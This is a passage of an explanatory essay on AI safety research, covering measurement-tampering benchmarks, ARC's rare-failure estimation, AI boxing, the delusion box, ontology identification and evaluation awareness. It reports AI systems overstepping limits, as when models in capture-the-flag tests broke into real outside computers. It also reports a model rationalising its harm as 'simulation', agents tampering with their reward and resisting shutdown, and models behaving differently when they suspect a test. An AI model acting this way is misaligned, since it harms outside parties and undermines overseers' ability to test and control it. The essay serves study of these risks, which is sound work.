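Other researchers turned the vault problem into an experiment before ARC had such an algorithm. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets in which each example pairs a text with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted set of easy examples, the measurements are always right. In a larger untrusted set, the measurements sometimes all indicate success when the outcome didn't occur. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones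 without access to the true answers for the untrusted set.

One dataset consists of short computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that initially holds a diamond. Three measurements cover the shine, hardness and description of what is in the vault afterwards. The dataset has 5,000 trusted programs for training and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real successes and 10% are fake ones. Another dataset contains stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. GPT-4 also predicts what an auditor in the story would find by looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to fool the auditor instead of earning the money.

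The score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The obvious method is to train a model to predict whether every measurement will be positive, but this can teach it to treat a good fake as a success. To see how well detection could go, the researchers also trained a model on the true answers, which real overseers wouldn't have. This made detection easy on the diamond programs, so the difficulty there, at least, was in finding the right distinction without those answers, as in the original vault. The researchers' own techniques did better than the simple ones on most of the datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance.

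These results are old, and Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the examples instead of training an AI to tamper. The 2026 lie-detector tests, in which scores fell on models trained to hide something, are a better guide to current models. ARC's recent measurements address the more basic question of whether anyone can predict a network's behaviour by analysing it.

### From unusual reasons to rare failures

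Until 2025, ARC looked for explanations without a clear test of whether an explanation was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) adopted a standard that anyone can check. A good explanation should let an algorithm estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing.

Sampling works badly when failures are rare, and safety often depends on avoiding rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of a million. A developer who tests it on 100,000 random tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing a disaster. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks, they should expect about a hundred disasters.

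An understanding of the network's structure could reveal the danger much sooner. In an example from ARC, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together. If each holds in one case out of a million and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the three chances separately takes roughly 3 million samples, while waiting for the catastrophe itself takes about a billion billion.

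The conditions may not be independent, just as the three guards might all fall for the same argument. Suppose the conditions are that a message contains a password, goes to an outsider and leaves no record. A model that leaked passwords on purpose would meet all three, so the true chance could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The explanation therefore has to include any such common cause.

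ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has a fairly short explanation with which a mechanistic algorithm can match sampling. If sampling would use *N* runs, the algorithm may use about as much computing, and its squared error should be no more than

(variance of the network's output) / *N*.

"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition here. Loosely, it means that the algorithm deduces its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that a few examples are typical. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 for 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%. Detecting that difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the algorithm can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

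An explanation could simply state the answer without explaining it. ARC prevents this by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. In another version of the conjecture, a second program builds the explanation while the network is training, using about as much compute as the training itself. Training a model would then cost developers about twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

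If this bold conjecture is true, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play any games, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) observe in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

### Predicting random networks

Wu and colleagues, all at ARC, tested the idea on the simplest case, an untrained network. They used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and usually replaces negative results with zero. The number of units in a layer is the network's width. The task was to estimate the network's average output over random inputs, given one particular set of random weights.

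For a single unit, a formula gives the average output. If the unit's input follows the standard bell curve and negative values are replaced with zero, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from a hundred random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. In a deep network the units influence one another, so the algorithm keeps a running summary of each layer: the averages, how much each unit varies, how pairs of units vary together, and if necessary the same for larger groups. It calculates each layer's summary from the one before, without running any inputs through the network.

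Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict accuracy target, their best algorithm beats sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial, though the main experiments used the more common kind described above. At width 256, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient for those with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed setting did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet optimised it for real hardware.

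The test most relevant to safety was estimating the probability of rare outputs, defined as those above a certain threshold. On 205 random networks, the researchers compared their algorithm with drawing 5,695 random samples, which took a similar amount of computing. For outputs with a probability of roughly one in 570,000, the algorithm's error was under 30% of the true probability, while sampling would almost always find none and give an estimate of zero. The algorithm remained the best of the methods they tried until the outputs were nearly a hundred times rarer than that.

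Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC under Christiano, says in the talk *Low probability estimation* that in earlier work on language models, methods that looked inside the model beat plain sampling but not all the alternatives. ARC then moved to random networks, where it could work out the mathematics.

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any method, including sampling, but said ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. In the first main round, however, which used networks with 32 layers, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* by AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest. The organisers made the networks wider and half as deep for the second round, which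 closed in October, to give ARC's type of method a better chance.

The conjecture is only that good algorithms exist, so it could still be true even if contestants don't find them in a summer. But this result suggests that depth may be a problem, because the networks were random and should have been among the easiest cases.

### Trained networks

The algorithm relies on the weights being random, but the networks people worry about are trained. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares ARC's task to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after each small change that training makes. ARC expects this step to be much harder, because training can make particular interactions among many units important, and the algorithm would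 need advice about which ones to track.

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how ARC hopes to use this. Developers would watch for structure as it forms during training, turn it into advice for the estimator, and use the estimator to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure. They would then train the model to reduce that chance, even if it had never produced a catastrophic output.

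In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 against such estimates to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still at an early stage in explaining trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Several of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC analysed a 10-parameter model that does this for lists of two and calculated that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC also more or less understands a 32-parameter model that handles lists of three.

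The next model ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 internal units do. One, for example, roughly keeps track of the largest number so far while leaving out one recent entry. The researchers learned enough to build a model by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they still couldn't explain the trained model's accuracy as well as sampling measures it. ARC says that explaining accuracy that well for most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough. The leading language models have trillions of parameters, billions of times as many as the 432-parameter model.

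This may be less of a problem than it looks from the raw numbers, because ARC doesn't plan to analyse large models by hand. It wants a method that finds explanations automatically, much as training finds the network. But the method that worked on the smallest model checks every region of possible inputs in turn, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the network's depth. ARC has yet to find a replacement that works on trained models of any size.

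### Harmless surprises and other doubts

Even with perfect explanations, anomaly detection would have to deal with harmless new reasons. A cleaner might take the diamond out, polish it and put it back, or the owners might install a different camera. If something new but harmless happens in one case out of 100, and a theft in one out of 100,000, the owners will get about a thousand false alarms for every theft. They could accept a looser explanation of what is normal, such as "the diamond was there at the start and the end". But an explanation loose enough to cover every harmless event may also cover some thefts.

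ARC's early answer was that an alarm at least gives developers a chance to shut the system down, investigate, and retrain it on the suspicious case. ARC acknowledged that this won't always be enough, because a shutdown could itself be disastrous in some settings, and people might be unable to judge the case even after an alarm flags it.

Estimating rare failures avoids the false alarms but requires a definition of failure. ARC suggests using a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that carefully investigate each output, but accepts that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. The estimated chance of the detector flagging an output could then be accurate and very low while the thefts continue. This is the vault problem again, and better estimates don't solve it. Christiano still thinks explanations could eventually help to define goals in terms of what causes the picture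 and not just the picture. But ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main obstacle.

A related objection comes from the debate around *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi. An explanation has limited room, and the natural way to fill it is with whatever makes the model perform well in training. A hidden plan to misbehave later may contribute nothing to that performance, so the explanation could leave it out. It would have to include such plans without also including the many other details that don't affect performance. In a 2026 reply, ARC says it has much clearer answers to most of the critique's questions than it had a year earlier, and describes them as bolder, though not necessarily more comforting.

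Others think ARC is attempting too much. One commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* liked its ideas but wanted a more modest project that tests the assumptions researchers already make when they analyse models, without aiming at a universal theory. Larger teams have moved in that direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's team had made a similar shift, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools that look inside them more urgent.

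ARC replies in *AlgZoo* that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complicated models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Both sides could be right. A developer who has to investigate a misbehaving model this month can't wait for a theory, but a partial explanation may miss the behaviour that matters.

Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks there is a less than even chance that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

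## Would a system that knew less about the real world be easier to contain?

A system needs a model of the world to work against the limits placed on it. For example, it can't mislead an overseer if it doesn't know it has one. Containment mostly restricts what comes out of a system, but the AI Alignment Forum's article on boxing also lists proposals to restrict what goes in and to put a virtual world between the system and the real one. Knowing less could make a system safer but also less useful.

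### Keeping facts out

Someone with the right instruments can learn about a computer's calculations from its timing, sound or magnetic field, and engineers generally assume that they can't stop every such leak. In *Side-channels*, the researcher davidad (2022) accepts this but argues that it is much easier to block information from getting into the computer.

A computer that works properly gets 5 when it adds 2 and 3, whether it is in London or in a universe with different physics, so nothing in the sum can show where it took place. The same is true of a calculation with trillions of steps, as long as it is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. Training an AI can be a calculation of this kind. The system inside then has only the data it was given and whatever it can infer from that data, while people outside can study the computer with any instrument they like.

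The data therefore have to be uninformative about our world. davidad's test is whether the same data would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, a theory physicists abandoned in the 1920s. Text from the web fails this test completely, while games of Go that a program plays against itself pass. A simulation of randomly shaped objects moving by Newton's laws comes close to passing, and would be more useful to engineers but somewhat riskier.

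Commenters doubted that any real computer is so well sealed, since even the way it rounds numbers reveals a little about its design, and an unknown fault might reveal more. davidad concedes that engineering is never perfect, but points out that random memory errors are rare and carry no useful information about life on Earth. *Side-channels* is persuasive on the narrow point that a carefully run system won't learn virology from stray signals. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022) goes further and puts the chance of an AI learning virology at zero if the data don't include it. That is too strong, because an AI can infer things the data don't state. Medical records from an epidemic, for example, would reveal a good deal about the virus.

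### What ignorance costs

If the AI choosing from the drug company's list of molecules knew nothing about human bodies, it couldn't pick out the slow poison on purpose, so the risk would fall to that of a random choice, but it couldn't pick out the cure either.

Go is the standard example of a subject that a system can master without knowing about the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without copying human games. In *go lives*, Lantz's guest calls another Go program, KataGo, "100% superhuman". The guest recalls that in 2017 people still gave the champion Ke Jie a chance against the earlier program AlphaGo, but thinks Ke Jie couldn't have won a single game. Yet a program that teaches itself Go learns nothing about its owners, however much it practices. davidad suggests that this may be why so many people feel sure that even an arbitrarily strong AlphaZero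 wouldn't kill them.

A language model, by contrast, has been trained on text about computers, persuasion and how researchers test AI before anyone puts it in a container. That text probably includes much of the debate about boxing. Developers can leave chosen subjects out of the training text, but it will still contain information about people, because people wrote it. The table gives some possibilities between a system that knows little about the world and a language model.

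| What the system learns about | What it could do | What its users would give up |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of one game | Play the game better than anyone | Everything else |
| Formal mathematics | Prove theorems that people have stated formally | Explanations in ordinary language, and help in choosing what to prove |
| Simple mechanics, with no facts about Earth | Design gears and levers | Medicine, law and anything else that involves people |
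| Human knowledge without computing or AI | Translate, teach history, help doctors | Programming |
| Human knowledge without virology | Most office work and programming | Help with vaccines and antiviral drugs |

The systems lower in the table can do more of the work that companies pay for, but they also have more knowledge to use in planning. A model's ignorance protects people only against plans that need the missing knowledge. For example, a model that has never read about viruses may still know a great deal about how to win an employee's trust.

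A post listed on the AI Alignment Forum argues for training the most advanced AIs only on texts in Sumerian, which died out as a spoken language about four thousand years ago. The training data would contain nothing about computers, but the resulting model might be hard to sell.

Mathematics looks more promising, since a proof doesn't depend on any fact about Earth. However, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a language model. Perhaps a system trained only on formal mathematics could have done the same, but it wouldn't have understood its users' questions in English.

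### The delusion box

When developers need a knowledgeable system, whether it has a reason to use its knowledge against them depends on its goal. Goals about the outside world are the worst for containment. The robot filling the cauldron had such a goal, and a box would get in its way much as the off switch did. A system that wants to make as much diamond as possible would have a reason to leave its box, because nearly all carbon is outside it. It might cooperate while its overseers made diamonds for it, but only as long as that worked better than getting out.

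A goal about the system's own inputs seems safer. If the system's only goal is a high number on its reward channel, it might be able to achieve that without leaving the box. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied what would happen if an agent had a "delusion box", a device that let it change its inputs before they reached it. Their agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computer program that could explain its observations. According to the reference article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward.

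The agent that seeks reward uses the box to give itself the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Not using it is worth at most

*Pr* + (1 − *P*),

even if the agent assumes that it would get full reward in a world with no box. The first amount exceeds the second once *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

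Two other agents deceive themselves. One uses its observations to judge whether it has reached its goal, so it shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Another wants to predict its inputs correctly, so it feeds itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box, because it can't learn anything from observations it made up itself.

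An agent that can give itself a perfect score may still be a problem for its overseers, because it keeps that score only while it survives. Ring and Orseau next let the surrounding world rewrite the agent's program, and argued that under some conditions the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It overwrites its reward but can still see everything else, so it can watch for danger. An agent that judges success by its observations would have to blind itself to get a perfect score, so it might first try to protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

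A company would have good reason to switch off a system that rewarded itself instead of working. If the chance of this happening is 1% each day, the system can expect to last about 100 days. If it cuts the chance to 0.1%, it can expect to last about 1,000 days and get ten times as much reward. So even a system whose goal is about its inputs has reasons to act on the outside world.

Ring and Orseau's argument covers a simplified case in which the agent's program either stays unchanged or becomes one that always takes the same action. The argument also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cared only about its reward until five o'clock would have no reason to survive until six, but it might still resist being switched off at four.

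Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for an AGI. But it would be a poor choice for containment, because almost everything it has yet to learn is outside the container.

Another reply is to give the agent goals about the world as its own model represents it, so that a fake reward no longer counts. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* compares this to a person who cares about health and relationships and so doesn't want artificial pleasure. The approach requires an accurate model. Hibbard notes that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may come to harm without any self-deception. The approach also gives the agent goals about the world again, and therefore a reason to leave the box.

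### Caring only about a formal problem

A system that cared only about mathematics could still have reasons to act in the physical world, depending on how its developers specified its goal. Physical events can't make a false theorem true, but they can affect whether the system finds a proof. If its goal is to *find* one, more computers would help and being switched off would not, so it would have the same reasons to act that the cauldron robot has.

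A safer program would score each candidate proof 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and return the best one it found. The score depends only on the proof, and the program never evaluates what would happen if it ran for longer. Go programs choose their moves in roughly this way. They search for a winning move on the board, and the search doesn't include actions in the outside world, such as cutting off the opponent's electricity.

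In Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a character called Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Her friend Bob replies that the proposal's safety depends on her ability to give the AI that goal and no other. The conversation ends with an AI confined to questions about what follows from the usual axioms of mathematics. Bob's objection still applies if developers train the system instead of writing its goal by hand, because a system that has learned to produce proofs may also have learned to pursue other goals.

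*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes a way to rely less on the system's goal. The overseers release only provably correct answers to formally stated questions, so the question determines what the answer can be. But a theorem can have many proofs, and the system can still send information to readers through its choice of proof.

### Diamonds and the discovery of the nucleus

Both the diamond-maker and the system meant to care only about its box need a goal that refers to particular things. MIRI uses the term "ontology identification" for the difficulty of making such a goal work. An ontology here is the set of things a model of the world contains, such as atoms or people. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamonds because they seem easy to define as carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms.

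Nobody knows how to give AIXI the goal of making diamonds. It explains its observations with arbitrary computer programs, and its builders understand only the programs' final outputs, which are predictions of what its webcam will show. A program may contain a detailed model of every atom in the room, but the builders don't know where to look for it or how it represents carbon. They could reward AIXI for seeing diamonds, but it would then put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

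Suppose the builders fix the representation themselves. Every model the AI considers must consist of atoms, with a "6" marking each carbon atom and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The AI counts the 6s that have exactly four other 6s on their lists. This works until the AI sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics, which show that atoms have parts. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and go on making diamonds. This AI can't, because it can believe only in worlds made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such world that fits the evidence contains a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the webcam. The developers have accidentally convinced the AI that it is in a box and that everything it cares about is outside, so it tries to make diamonds in the imaginary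 world around that computer.

If the AI changes its theory of the world, it has to restate its goal in the new theory's terms. De Blanc (2011) named this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a paper written at the institute now called MIRI. One of the paper's examples is an agent that keeps a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. After the agent adopts quantum theory, its model may not contain atoms.

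De Blanc tested a solution on a very small problem. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places to stand, and its goal is to reach the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at either end but can't tell the middle places apart. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the two models that best lets each predict the other, including where a step leads and what the agent will see. In the best of ten runs, the ends matched the ends, and the new middle place corresponded about half to each of the old inner ones. Under this translation, the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

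The translation works less well if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. It would give full value to the new second place and about half value to the middle one, although nobody decided that the middle should be worth half. A diamond-maker that discovers neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the same parts as human ones. De Blanc called the translation method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

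A goal about inputs avoids the crisis, because the webcam's signals stay the same whatever theory explains them. De Blanc rejected such goals, arguing that reward is only a proxy for the changes builders want and that an agent may manipulate the reward.

A commenter on Arbital's entry thinks much of the difficulty in the diamond example comes from how it is set up, because nobody would define a goal by pointing at parts of a fixed model. A system that had learned what "diamond" means could relearn it the same way under a new theory. This is a strong reply for new physics. Jewellers could still recognise diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus, and a language model can already describe a diamond in terms of atoms or protons. But understanding the word doesn't make diamonds the system's goal, and the commenter agrees that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a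 problem. The Alignment Research Center considers ELK closely related to ontology identification.

### Why not tell it to care only about the box?

The same difficulty affects the instruction to care only about what is in the box. Suppose the box is a computer in a locked room. The developers would have to say whether it includes the power cable, and whether a replacement disk becomes part of it. They would also have to find the computer in the system's own model of the world, which may represent it in a way they don't recognise. The system could ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would then have to identify the programmers, and Arbital points out that this can raise the same problem.

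Even a perfect definition of the box wouldn't be enough, because a system that values only what happens inside it still has a reason to protect its electricity supply, which comes from outside. Making the system ignore everything outside the box when it plans would require an exact rule for which outside causes and effects it may consider, since its questions come from outside and its answers go back out. Nobody has such a rule for a system that knows it is a computer in a room. The Go program doesn't need one because its calculations are only about a board.

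### Life in a simulated world

A system could also learn about a rich world other than ours. Chalmers suggested testing AI in virtual worlds, and *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) develops the idea in detail. A "simbox" could be as simple as a text adventure or as elaborate as the simulation in *The Matrix*. The AIs inside would grow up in a low-technology world with no words for computers or simulations, and magic would replace technology so that researchers could see how inventive the AIs were. The aim is to find out whether AIs of a particular design treat others well once they become powerful. Researchers would let little or nothing out of the simulation except a score, unless the likely benefit justified the risk.

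Cannell argues that an agent raised in a simulated fantasy world would be easy to contain however good its design, because ability depends on what a mind has had the chance to learn. A genius born in a village in 400 BCE might have become Plato but would more likely have been a farmer. Developers who liked the results could then train the same design on real-world data. But this second system would know about computers and people, so the first agent's good behaviour would be weaker evidence of how the second would behave than it seems. A more realistic simulation would be a better test, but it would also give its inhabitants more clues about the people who built it.

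The inhabitants might also come to doubt that their world is real. Cannell worries less about escape than about this doubt distorting the test, because agents who think they are being judged may behave well only for that reason. They could suspect this without knowing about computers, since, as Cannell points out, human societies have repeatedly come to believe in an afterlife that rewards good conduct. Cannell proposes giving the agents religions that promise no such reward, or that judge them on something unrelated to kindness, which implies that the idea of being judged would be hard to keep out.

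Even a slight suspicion that it is being tested could be enough to make an agent behave. Suppose an agent would gain 1 unit by misbehaving in the real world and lose 99 by misbehaving in a test. It does better to behave whenever it puts the chance of a test above 1%. Overseers might welcome this caution in a system they have already released, but during a test it hides the behavior they are trying to measure. Cannell's agents would have to come up with the idea that they are in a test themselves, whereas today's language models were trained on many stories and research papers that discuss it.

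## Do AI systems recognise when their surroundings are real?

A test in an artificial setting predicts how a system will behave in the real world only if the system acts the same way in both. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, so regulators learned very little from the results about how much the cars polluted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could come to do something similar without anyone intending it, because its training text includes so much about how researchers test AI.

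Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two ways this awareness could spoil a test. A model might hide a dangerous skill, because showing it could lead the developers to retrain or withdraw the model. Or it might act more honestly and cooperatively than it would in real use.

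Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. The agent that lost 99 units for misbehaving in a test behaved well whenever it had the slightest suspicion that it was in one. But a model that thinks its surroundings are fake, and that nobody minds what it does there, has no reason to worry about hurting anyone. If it thinks this about the real world, it may do real harm.

### How well models recognise a test

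Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Of these, 413 came from tests and the rest from real use, such as coding sessions and chats that people had shared. The wording of the question affected scores, and using one fixed set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose the best few questions for each model. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same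 company's older ones.

Some of this may have little to do with recognising tests. In one part of the study, every model rated real transcripts written by Claude as more realistic than those written by other models, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the answers. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

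Models sometimes question whether their surroundings are real without being prompted. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in some sets. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed.

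Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six openly available models said with their internal activity. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and used the average difference in internal activity between the two as a signal. In the part of each model where it worked best, this signal scored above 0.7 at distinguishing real users' messages from questions in an honesty test. The researchers then collected 3,000 answers to the honesty test from each model. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and for one model the figure was 99.8%.

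The signal predicted which answers would mention a test little better than a random pattern of activity did. The models may often register a test without saying so, or the signal may partly track something simpler, such as how neatly the question is written. Artificially strengthening the signal made the models mention tests more, so it probably has some connection with recognising them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found a similar internal distinction and suggested that models may easily identify current tests of deception as artificial.

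Models' awareness of being tested has already made one assessment hard to complete. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which says that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in early versions of the model. But the model talked so much about being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) was also concerned that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's own results for the model. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

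At the time, nobody at METR or Anthropic knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's computers that January. The break-in happened during a test, so METR's statement about public use was still true. But a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence if nobody has searched thoroughly for them.

### Four exercises that were online

Anthropic began searching its records in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and a much longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September. The second study added a fourth incident.

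All four happened in a type of exercise called capture the flag, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had noticed. The instructions didn't say which computers were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop the public versions from carrying out cyberattacks.

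| Model | Harm | What it made of its surroundings | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and got into a security company's database | A simulation | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's systems and copied files | A replica of the internet, then real | It stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Copied a real company's user data and altered records | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
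| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. The harm from Mythos 5 could easily have been greater, but its software was public for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that examine new software for threats.

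The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which turned up in August while Anthropic was gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

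That is reassuring about the most obvious cases, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search, because a search that misses a third of such incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal.

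### Mythos 5 and the "simulation"

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that releasing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. That date was correct, but Mythos 5 took it as a sign that somebody had staged the environment.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the model acted as it did because it believed the internet was fake. They cut the transcript off at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there many times. If its actions depended on that belief, evidence that the internet was real should change them.

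In re-runs, the researchers added signs that the system was real just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to releasing the software. The share of re-runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of re-runs with or without these signs. It reliably gave up its original route only when a line in the transcript explicitly stated that the computer was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of re-runs.

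The model's recent activity also made it more likely to continue what it was doing. When the researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, it stopped at once in 90% of re-runs, but in only 40% when the same reminder came three steps earlier. Careful instructions at the start of a thousand-step task may therefore not be enough to contain a system.

In a re-run, the model continues from a transcript that already contains many hours of its work, and sometimes its misconduct, so it may behave worse than it would from a fresh start. Comparing two edited versions of the same transcript is therefore more reliable than relying on the rate from any one version.

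The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1% and treated 72% as part of the simulation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original. Still, the copies could evidently recognise a real system when they had no task to finish.

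In one test, the researchers paused the run and asked the model for the probability that the target was real. It said 5%. When they asked why it was carrying on despite a 5% chance of harm, it replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and the real figure was 1 to 2% or less. It also made the fair point that its next step was harmless preparation, but it had no new evidence about the target. In 56% of such exchanges, the model went back to saying that there was no risk, and in only 7% did it stop or do less.

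Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. It also found recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm. For example, suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that its surroundings are real go from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. An unbiased model could still think it was probably in a simulation, but attacking a company that had a 9% chance of being real would be reckless.

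### Two models that recognised a real company

The internal research model checked its surroundings more thoroughly. Its target computer shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for that computer. It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. In its reasoning, the model counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece counted 66%. When the researchers replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

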